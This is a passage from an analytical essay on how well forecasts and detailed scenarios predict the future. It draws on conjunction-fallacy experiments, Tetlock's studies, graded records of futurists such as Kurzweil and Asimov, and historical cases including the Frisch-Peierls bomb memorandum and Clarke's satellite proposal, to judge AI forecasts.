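How a question is asked can make the error much less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before answering the combined question.

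Gigerenzer took results like these as evidence that the fallacy disappears when people judge frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky argued instead that counting people makes it easier to notice that one group lies inside the other, which should help only if someone compares the two groups. To test this, they asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Of the 36 students who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. But the median answer was 13 to 20 among the 33 students who estimated only bank tellers, and "more than 50" among the 31 who estimated only feminist bank tellers.

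So the frequency wording didn't remove the effect when people saw only one version. Readers of a scenario usually see only the detailed story, not the bare claim it supports. They could compare the two by also writing down a probability for the bare claim and checking that they haven't given the story a higher one.

Knowing the conjunction rule helps in a direct comparison, but not reliably. In a version of the Linda problem that made the comparison easy to see, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still rated "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the error either. When Tversky and Kahneman asked practising doctors to rank symptoms by likelihood, the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time.

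Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed these problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how often readers of ordinary forecasts go wrong. The forecasting problems also added only one cause, so the experiments don't show whether ten further steps would raise a reader's estimate more, or whether a long story would eventually seem too specific.

### When experts imagine many futures

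Scenario writers spend far longer with a story than their readers do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a situation closer to theirs in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which examined the forecasts of roughly 280 experts. The online magazine Cato Unbound describes two styles of thinking he found among them. "Hedgehogs" confidently explain events with one big theory. "Foxes" draw on many sources and analytical tools, and are less sure of themselves. The foxes generally made better forecasts.

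Tetlock found an exception when he tested a technique that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story leading to each. Tetlock had his experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the probabilities experts gave the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

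The exercise made the experts' forecasts worse, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. According to Caplan, the foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most affected, while the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities. Caplan quotes Tetlock's example of imagining that Quebec leaves Canada, and then that the Maritimes, on the Atlantic coast, stay close to Ontario while Alberta moves closer to the United States. As the plot becomes more specific, it gets "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Open-minded specialists are presumably the most affected because they know enough to imagine such plots in detail and see few reasons to reject them.

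The same thing can happen when experts think about the past. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how professional observers of world politics judge alternative histories. Those strongly committed to a theory tended to reject the idea that events could easily have gone differently. Encouraging experts to work through particular what-ifs could change their minds. But the more effort they put into exploring alternatives, the more they risked judging too many of them too likely.

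The stories may not have caused all of this inflation, because splitting a question into alternatives can inflate estimates by itself. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked 196 Stanford students to write down the last digit of their phone number, then estimate the percentage of American married couples with exactly that many children. The average estimates for the digits 0 to 9 added up to 199%, although the true percentages can't total more than 100%. The question contained no story, and each student had only concentrated on one possibility and neglected the others. Tetlock's exercise combined splitting with storytelling, so we can't tell from its total of 158% how much each contributed.

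Tetlock's results give reason to ask whether the repeated drafts and tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* made its authors more confident than the evidence justified. But his experts imagined many futures, while someone who spends a year on one main story may overestimate only that story's probability. The probabilities could then still add up to 100%, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem.

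A forecaster who concentrates on one story may also set its dates too early, in addition to the effect of adding up the most likely duration of each step. Kahneman and Tversky say that people tend to predict from a specific scenario and give too little weight to statistics about similar cases. They give the example of students and professors, who commonly underestimate how long academic projects will take even though they know they have this bias.

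Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a company's plan to automate AI research makes a clear story. The plan could fail because of a chip shortage, an accident, a new law, or a technical problem nobody has thought of, but each of these stories may seem unconvincing on its own. Tversky and Kahneman consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

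### Splitting a forecast into successive steps

Splitting a question into alternatives, as with the numbers of children, tends to raise the total, while splitting an event into successive steps tends to lower the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman summarise earlier experiments in which people judged the probability that two events would both happen, that the first would happen, and that the second would happen given the first. The direct estimate for both events was generally higher than the product of the other two estimates.

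This bears on the dispute between Carlsmith and his critics. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the gap to people overestimating the probability of the pair. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's suspicion of multiplying probabilities across stages could reply that the direct estimate was right and people set the probabilities of the separate steps too low. The inconsistency alone can't show who is right, because the chain rule requires the figures to agree but doesn't determine which of them to change.

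Estimating the parts of a problem helps people avoid contradicting themselves. In the percentage version of the heart attack problem, the error rate fell from 65% to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that splitting up a problem gives some protection against the conjunction fallacy. Testing whether it also makes forecasts more accurate requires events whose outcomes become known.

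### Training forecasters to use scenarios

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analysed the first two years of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In those years, volunteers gave probabilities for 199 political outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

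In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Within each of these three groups, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see how others had answered, and some worked in teams. The nine resulting conditions had an average of 177 people each, or about 530 in each of the three training groups.

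Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees (diagrams of how events might branch). It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, trainees also learned to examine their assumptions, identify what drives events, and consider best and worst cases. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average the estimates of polls, models and experts, and extend trends where they could. It also covered overconfidence and the habit of looking only for evidence that supports one's view.

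The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the score is 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

Both types of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. The table shows averages of the scores Mellers and colleagues report for the three ways of working, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better.

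| Training in year 1 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In these averages, scenario training helped mostly in the first week, when forecasters had the least information about how a question would turn out and perhaps benefited most from considering more possibilities. The advantage of probability training lasted until the end. For the second year, the researchers kept only the most effective methods from the first, so they dropped scenario training. Forecasters with probability training again did better than those without it.

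These results seem to conflict with Tetlock's, since imagining more futures improved forecasts in the tournament but made them worse in his study. The most likely explanation is that the tournament's training included rules for controlling the imagined futures, such as the one Tetlock's experts broke when their totals reached 158%. But the two studies also differed in their participants and questions, and the training combined several lessons, so we can't tell which lesson improved the forecasts. Tetlock, who was one of the tournament researchers, still supports using scenarios. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining plausible imagined futures with estimates of how likely each one is.

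The tournament tested a short course on thinking about scenarios, which asks much less of forecasters than writing a connected history of several years. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts over much longer periods, using questions from 1988 and 1997 that they could fully settle only in 2022. The forecasters estimated the risk that countries' borders or nuclear status would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change rarely and have known causes, which makes them very different from AI. The forecasters also judged separate risks and did not derive each development from the one before.

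None of the participants in these experiments forecast a sequence of new technologies over several years. The results give readers of AI scenarios a reason to distrust the confidence that a detailed story produces, but they don't measure how accurate the story's writer is. To test the effect on readers directly, researchers could give one group of forecasters a full scenario and another group only its main claims, then score both groups' probabilities for the same dated events. Testing the writers' accuracy requires comparing their forecasts with what happened.

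## Scored collections of past technology forecasts

Several researchers have counted how many old technology forecasts came true. The share ranges from almost none to more than 90%. Some of that variation reflects real differences between forecasters and between subjects, but much of it comes from how the graders counted.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright assessed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

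Albright recruited eight experts from industry and universities, who graded each forecast independently on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016) explains the grades in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that the innovation hadn't happened yet but still might. A 4 meant that the forecast was wrong, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

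The best grades went to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The worst-graded forecasts included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence. Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

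His rule was fairly strict. If six judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other two a 3, the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed, even though most of the panel thought it had come true. Forecasts of innovations that were merely late also failed, as did forecasts of those that may never happen. So the 45% is the share of forecasts that came true on time, and the share that eventually come true may be higher.

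Fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's hundred likely innovations came true on time, though they had expected to do much better. They wrote that for each innovation a responsible person could be found who thought it very likely by 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser rejected a more charitable reading, that they meant only that most of the innovations had perhaps a 65 to 90% chance, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the hundred likelier innovations more than an 83% chance.

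That shows poor calibration, but it doesn't show that anyone else would have chosen better. Nobody in 1967 asked a panel of experts to give probabilities for the same hundred innovations, so Muehlhauser had nothing to compare the 45% with. Nearly every study of this kind lacks such a comparison.

### Whether something happens, and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate overall than qualitative ones. But expert forecasts had the best record on whether the event happened at all, and Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting this,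 while quantitative methods are best at predicting when an event will happen.

This fits Kokotajlo's account of his 2021 essay, which is that he got the order of events by reasoning but the years partly by luck. It also supports his practice of taking dates and quantities from measured trends. But the comparison is weaker if the experts and the quantitative forecasters were predicting different events, because a group that mostly predicts likely events will be right more often, whatever its method.

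Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Reviews of individual futurists, however, have found more optimism. Scientific American, reviewing Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014, concluded that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. *Futurism's Track Record* also describes futurists as often too optimistic about timing. This difference may be because a grader can measure the error in a date only once the event has happened. A prediction that is thirty years overdue and still unfulfilled has no final error to include in the average, so the worst cases of optimism may be missing from it. Science-fiction writers may also be more optimistic than people who write forecasts for governments and companies.

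The most favorable result comes from military technology. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, several authors forecast what armies would have by 2020, from unmanned vehicles and missiles to electronic warfare. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts assess these forecasts, and the average accuracy was 0.76. Their later summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. It also reports large differences between forecasts about gathering and processing information and forecasts about technologies with mainly physical effects.

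An average accuracy of 0.76 doesn't necessarily mean that 76% of the forecasts came true, because a judge may give partial credit to a statement that was partly right. Comparing it with the 45% for Kahn and Wiener therefore doesn't show that military forecasters are much better. They may also have had an easier task, because armies plan their purchases many years ahead and pay for the research, so someone who knew their plans already knew something about the equipment of 2020.

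### Three science-fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted a test more relevant to AI. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common reply was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To check, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, but he excluded the fiction that had made them famous.

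Arb collected 475 files containing about a third of the three men's non-fiction and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. With the help of contractors, it graded each one as right, wrong, or ambiguous (a category that included near misses). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The table shows Karnofsky's counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead. He calculated the first percentage without the ambiguous cases. The second counts them as failures.

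| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also predicted that people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would invent time travel. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, says that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

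Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a "prescient" prediction with no trend behind it. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein only 1 of 17. The three writers did about equally well on the easier ones, with 42%, 45% and 42% right, so Heinlein's poor result comes entirely from his harder predictions.

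Oddly, though, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the hard predictions than on the easy ones. With so few cases, this may be chance. But the graders also knew how the predictions had turned out, and people rarely call a wrong prediction "prescient", so they may have been more likely to rate the successful ones as difficult.

The grades are open to argument. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots. A reader pointed out that Heinlein had meant central control of every plane, and Arb changed the grade to ambiguous.

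In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Of ten predictions that matched Arb's, the model gave seven the same grade as Arb did, even though Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the grades closer to Arb's. The model found between 12 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run, so the denominator of the hit rate depended on how the text was divided into predictions.

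### How Kurzweil scores both 86% and 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that information technology improves at a predictable exponential rate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure that his supporters often cite.

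Dan Luu, a software engineer who has graded many futurists' predictions, gives Kurzweil 7%, or 4 correct predictions out of 59, compared with the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. One reason for the gap is that they graded different lists. Kurzweil counted only his predictions for 2009, all from one book. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that draws on several books and includes many predictions for 2019. An article by Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the 86% and pointed readers to that list.

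They also disagree about what makes a prediction correct. Kurzweil predicted computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. He counts this as correct because some such displays existed in 2009, and says he never claimed they would be common. Luu marks a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses as wrong. Pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so he thinks a few specialised uses don't make the prediction correct. Luu has the better argument, since a forecaster deserves no credit for predicting something that already exists.

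Luu is also strict about predictions with several parts. Kurzweil wrote that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks this as wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. For 2019, Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Luu marks the whole prediction as wrong because only neural networks were widely used, and not genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by a process modelled on natural selection. This is logically correct, but the hit rate doesn't show that Kurzweil was right about neural networks, which matters to anyone interested in AI forecasting.

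Kurzweil's rule on timing is much looser. He counts a prediction as essentially correct if it looks likely to come true within a few years, because his predictions were for whole decades, not single years. The number of predictions he counts has also changed. In *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie reports an earlier count of only 108 predictions in the same book, of which Kurzweil judged 102 (94%) correct or nearly so.

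Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), twice organised outside volunteers to assess Ray Kurzweil's predictions. In the second assessment, which covered his predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about the rest (Slashdot, *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*).

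| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 for 2009 | 94% correct or nearly so |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or nearly so |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | About as many true as false |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true, 67% false or weakly false |
| Luu | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% correct |

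Luu also objects to the volunteers' figures. The percentages for 2019 come from adding up all the individual votes, which could distort the total because some volunteers skipped predictions. Averaging the votes on each prediction instead leaves only 3 of the 105 as "true". The skipped predictions matter less than he suggests, because 24 of the 34 volunteers graded all 105 predictions and cast about 82% of the votes. Averaging also pulls results towards the middle whenever volunteers disagree, so it lowers the share of "false" predictions from 52% to 30% as well as the share of "true" ones from 12% to 3%.

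His criticism of the 2009 assessment is stronger, because that assessment had only about three grades per prediction and one was always Armstrong's. Still, the volunteers had less at stake than Kurzweil and gave partial credit where Luu gave none, so their results are probably the best of the five. Those results suggest that about half of Kurzweil's predictions held up after ten years and about a quarter after twenty. This fits the finding by Fye and colleagues that accuracy falls with time.

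Even a neutral grader has trouble with vague wording. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that "X is Y" can mean that X is Y always, usually, sometimes, or at least once. Another suggests that misunderstandings count against Kurzweil on balance, since most predictions he didn't intend to make would be false.

### Is the record acceptable?

Karnofsky considers the record of futurists "fine". He notes that people who make interesting predictions about technology often get 40 to 50% of them right, and that their real failing is overconfidence. Luu considers it poor. He graded the people on a Wikipedia list of well-known futurists and found that none did well. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon, the author of *Futurewise*, 10%. Among the predictions he could judge, several others got none right, including Gerard O'Neill, who expected many space colonies by about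 2010.

Both samples consist of famous people, which may bias them even though neither man chose his futurists for being right or wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's article suggested that science-fiction writers whose ideas looked silly later might have lost their reputations, which would make the Big Three look better than typical writers. Luu's sample may have the opposite bias, since a person can become a well-known futurist by making startling claims, which are usually wrong.

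Luu also chose examples of good forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias his results. They include the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan, and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s. He remembered them because they had been right, so they are weak evidence about which methods work. A fair test would also include people who used the same methods and were wrong.

The predictions also differed in difficulty, which makes the records harder to compare. Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, but he mostly bets against people who have made rash claims, a strategy that can't identify a big change until it is already very likely. Yegge got about half of his predictions right, but he was mostly looking five to ten years ahead and expected moderate changes. Clarke had a similar hit rate over at least thirty years.

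Some correct predictions also deserve less credit than they get. Kurzweil is famous for predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of information, but IEEE Spectrum points out that people in France were already using almost three million terminals for online services in 1987. Luu makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's correct predictions, one of which was that there would be no global economic collapse.

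The treatment of vague predictions explains part of the disagreement, but not most of it. Luu thinks a near miss is still a miss, so he objects to Karnofsky leaving near misses out. Counting every ambiguous case as a failure lowers Clarke's score from 47% to 40% and Asimov's from 44% to 35%. Luu accepts that even after this sort of correction, the writers do much better than the futurists he assessed. He would also leave out some predictions that Arb marked as right, such as claims that something "may well" happen, which can't be wrong. Leniency can matter a lot, since Luu gives Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his predictions as written, but 7 or 8 if getting the general direction right is enough.

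Karnofsky and Luu agree that the science-fiction writers got roughly a third to a half of their predictions right and that the boldest futurists did worse. They mainly disagree about how much this should reassure anyone about forecasts of AI. Karnofsky argues that such forecasts deserve to be taken seriously even if nobody can tell whether they are like Asimov's, with about half of the hard ones right, or like Heinlein's, which he considers close to worthless. He also thinks that today's forecasters put in far more work than the Big Three did. Luu replies that hundreds of pages of analysis and carefully stated probabilities add little if the most important inputs are guesses.

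Karnofsky is right that a forecast of something enormous can deserve attention even when it may turn out to be worthless. But this is a reason to prepare for what AI forecasters describe, not a reason to believe it will happen. A government can use a forecast with a 35% chance of being right to decide whether to study a risk, but a company needs a more reliable one to decide whether to build a factory for a product that must arrive in a particular year.

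### Big ideas and knowledge of the subject

Luu attributes the poor results to futurists applying a few big ideas to every subject without understanding the subjects well. Kurzweil's big idea is accelerating exponential growth. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He based this on a claim that it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu puts the actual figures at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kaku's big idea was quantum mechanics. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but thought fibre optics would survive, partly because he considered only fibre optics a "quantum" technology.

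This resembles Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, forecast worse than foxes. Luu says he had finished nearly all of his analysis before he read other evaluations, so he was not simply repeating Tetlock's conclusion. But he judged the quality of each person's reasoning after learning how the predictions had turned out, and bad reasoning is easier to find when you know the answer was wrong.

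One of Dixon's predictions failed because of a single step in its reasoning. In 1998 he correctly predicted that phone lines would become cheaper, and he inferred that by 2005 people would have a large number of them at home. That inference did not account for his own forecast that mobile phones and digital technology would spread, which would remove most of the reason for having extra lines.

Dixon also made a correct prediction for the wrong reason. He predicted that people who were serious about protecting their data would back it up online, which many now do. He reasoned that hard disks had grown so large that backing one up would take thousands of floppy disks. But portable disks and tapes that held much more already existed, and people mostly chose online backup because it was convenient.

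Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s are Luu's best example of forecasters who did know their subject. In internal memos, they foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other programs and could matter more than any operating system. They also described how Microsoft might lose control of the internet as a result. A decade later, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get significant market share. Luu thinks Ballmer had information just as good as his predecessors'. Knowing the subject therefore isn't enough for this kind of forecast, though it may be necessary.

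One piece of evidence against Luu's view has turned out to be wrong. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that AI experts' predictions of when advanced AI would arrive looked no different from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. The correction removes a reason to think expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the experts' predictions were more accurate.

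### From separate predictions to sequences

These collections mostly treat each prediction separately, so they provide some evidence of how often a single step in a step-by-step forecast turns out right, but not of how often a whole sequence does. Even for single steps, the evidence is indirect. The chain rule requires the probability that an innovation happens given that earlier ones have happened, but Albright's panel recorded only whether each innovation happened.

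Three predictions with a 45% chance each will all come true about 9% of the time if they are independent, and up to 45% of the time if they share a cause. The accuracy of Kahn and Wiener's list varied so much by field that a common cause seems likely, at least within computing. Cheaper chips, for example, would have made many of their computing forecasts more likely to come true.

Besides the list, Kahn and Wiener's book contains what they called "surprise-free projections", which would allow a better test. These describe how the world as a whole might develop if current trends continued without any great shock. Kahn and Wiener warned that such a projection could be more probable than any of 999 alternatives and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true. Muehlhauser suggests that comparing these projections with the real world of 2000 would be informative, but he looked only at the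 list. To test a step-by-step forecast properly, a grader would also have to check whether events happened in the predicted order, and whether later predictions failed more often after earlier ones had failed.

### What the advantage of computing means for AI

The 80% for computing and communications is the most encouraging figure in these studies for anyone forecasting AI. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about robots and other autonomous systems were more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't explain why from their data. Albright wondered whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had made computing more predictable. If so, AI forecasts should also be more accurate for as long as similar trends continue, as the growth in time horizons has so far.

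Kurzweil's record shows that forecasts about computing can also be unreliable. Most of his predictions were about computing, yet the volunteers judged two-thirds of the ones he made for 2019 to be false or weakly false. According to Slashdot, he did particularly badly on virtual reality. For instance, he predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people believe the caller was in the room. Kahn and Wiener's successful predictions were much less specific. One of them, "pervasive business use of computers," could come true in many ways and didn't require people to prefer one product to another.

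The better record of computing forecasts should therefore apply best to broad claims about what AI systems will be able to do, such as the prediction that they will write more of the world's software. It gives much less support to a claim that a particular product will be popular by a given year. It also gives little indication of how fast progress would be once AI was speeding up its own development, because none of the computing trends in these collections had gone through such a change.

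Most AI scenarios also move from technology to its effects on companies, governments and armies. Arb's grades suggest that forecasts of such effects are less reliable. Karnofsky counted predictions about what technology could do separately from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Excluding ambiguous cases, the three writers together got 51% of the technological predictions right, but only 35% of the others. All three did worse on the second kind, and Asimov's score fell from 73% to 32%. A reader using these hit rates to judge an AI scenario should check which kind of prediction each step is.

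## Historical cases: earlier technologies reasoned out in advance

To see how a mistake in one step of a forecast affects the later steps, we need to follow the whole argument from its original text to what happened. Scored collections of forecasts don't show this. The four arguments below are about the atomic bomb, communication satellites, space colonies, and machines that design better machines. They were chosen with hindsight and are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they can't give a success rate, but they can suggest why some step-by-step forecasts hold up despite mistakes and others don't.

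### The atomic bomb

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, secretly told the British government that a "super-bomb" was possible. According to Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), this was the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials in Britain or America.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Ordinary uranium can't sustain this chain reaction by itself, because over 99% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons as they slow down. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would also be weak, because the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had split. Frisch and Peierls therefore considered nearly pure uranium-235, the form that makes up the other 0.7%.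 In that material, fast neutrons could carry the chain reaction, which would take only billionths of a second.

A small lump still won't explode, because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is called the critical mass. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 cm on average before hitting a nucleus, and that a sphere needed a radius 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. Such a sphere would weigh about 600 grams. The modern figure is 46 kg, about 77 times as much.

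| Step in the memorandum | What happened |
|---|---|
| A bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235 | Held for uranium bombs |
| Fast neutrons split it at almost every collision | Wrong, because many collisions only deflect the neutron |
| About 600 grams is enough | Wrong by a factor of about 77 |
| Thermal diffusion can separate enough at an affordable cost | Partly held: separation worked, but mainly by other methods and at a cost Britain couldn't meet |
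| Two pieces brought together quickly explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite | Held, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 times as powerful |
| The bomb destroys a city centre, and its radiation kills civilians | Held |

Most of the error in Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass came from the fission cross-section, which measures how large a target a nucleus presents to a neutron. They assumed 10 barns, but *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the best modern value as 1.2. Starting with a cross-section about 8.3 times too large makes the critical radius too small by the same factor. Mass depends on the cube of the radius, so this mistake alone would have made their answer nearly 600 times too low.

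Other mistakes partly cancelled that mistake. Frisch and Peierls ignored scattering, which keeps neutrons inside the uranium longer, and assumed too low a density for the metal. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) points out that physicists already had better values for both scattering and fission in 1940.

The error in the critical mass also made their estimates of production time and raw uranium too low. Frisch and Peierls thought that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of enriched uranium a day, enough to reach their critical mass in six days. The same plant would need about 15 months to make the true critical mass of 46 kg. In the Nuclear Museum's copy of the memorandum, they estimated that a few hundred pounds of raw uranium would have to be treated. The true critical mass requires more than six tonnes, even if the plant wastes nothing.

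Frisch and Peierls's conclusion that an atomic bomb was feasible held up because it required only a critical mass small enough for a large industrial country to produce and an aircraft to carry. A critical mass of 46 kg meets both conditions, but ten tonnes would not have. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) can therefore describe their estimate of the critical mass as far too low and their analysis as "fundamentally sound".

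Frisch and Peierls also identified the critical size as the weak point in their estimate and proposed experiments to check it. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, soon saw from an American measurement that their figure must be too small and organised new measurements in Liverpool. By the summer of 1941, the British MAUD committee put the critical mass at 9 kg, or 43 kg on pessimistic assumptions. That November, an American committee estimated 2 to 100 kg but still considered a bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

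They were wrong, however, to call the critical size "the only uncertainty". They thought the cost was "certainly not prohibitive", but German bombing and a shortage of money made large separation plants impractical in Britain, so the project came to depend on American industry, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) explains. They also expected separation to take several months at best, but Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had to wait until early 1945 for amounts close to a critical mass, according to *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021).

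The memorandum also helped to cause what it predicted. It led the British government to set up the MAUD committee. *Piles of piles* (2020) ranks the committee's report as the most important stimulus to the American project in the summer of 1941, apart from America's own scientific reviews. Without the memorandum, the bomb might have been built later, or not during the war at all. This influence makes the forecast less impressive as a prediction of what governments would do, but it could not have affected the critical mass.

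### Communication satellites

The bomb soon influenced another forecast, Arthur C. Clarke's *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (1945), which proposed using three space stations to relay radio and television around the world. Clarke sent the article to the magazine *Wireless World* on 13 August 1945, a week after Hiroshima, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*.

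He started from the fact that a satellite takes longer to circle the Earth the further away it is. For a circular orbit,

r³ = GMT² / 4π²

where r is the distance from the Earth's centre, T is the time for one orbit, M is the Earth's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Setting T to one day gives a distance of about 42,000 km. A satellite at that distance above the equator turns with the Earth, so it stays over the same spot and an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently.

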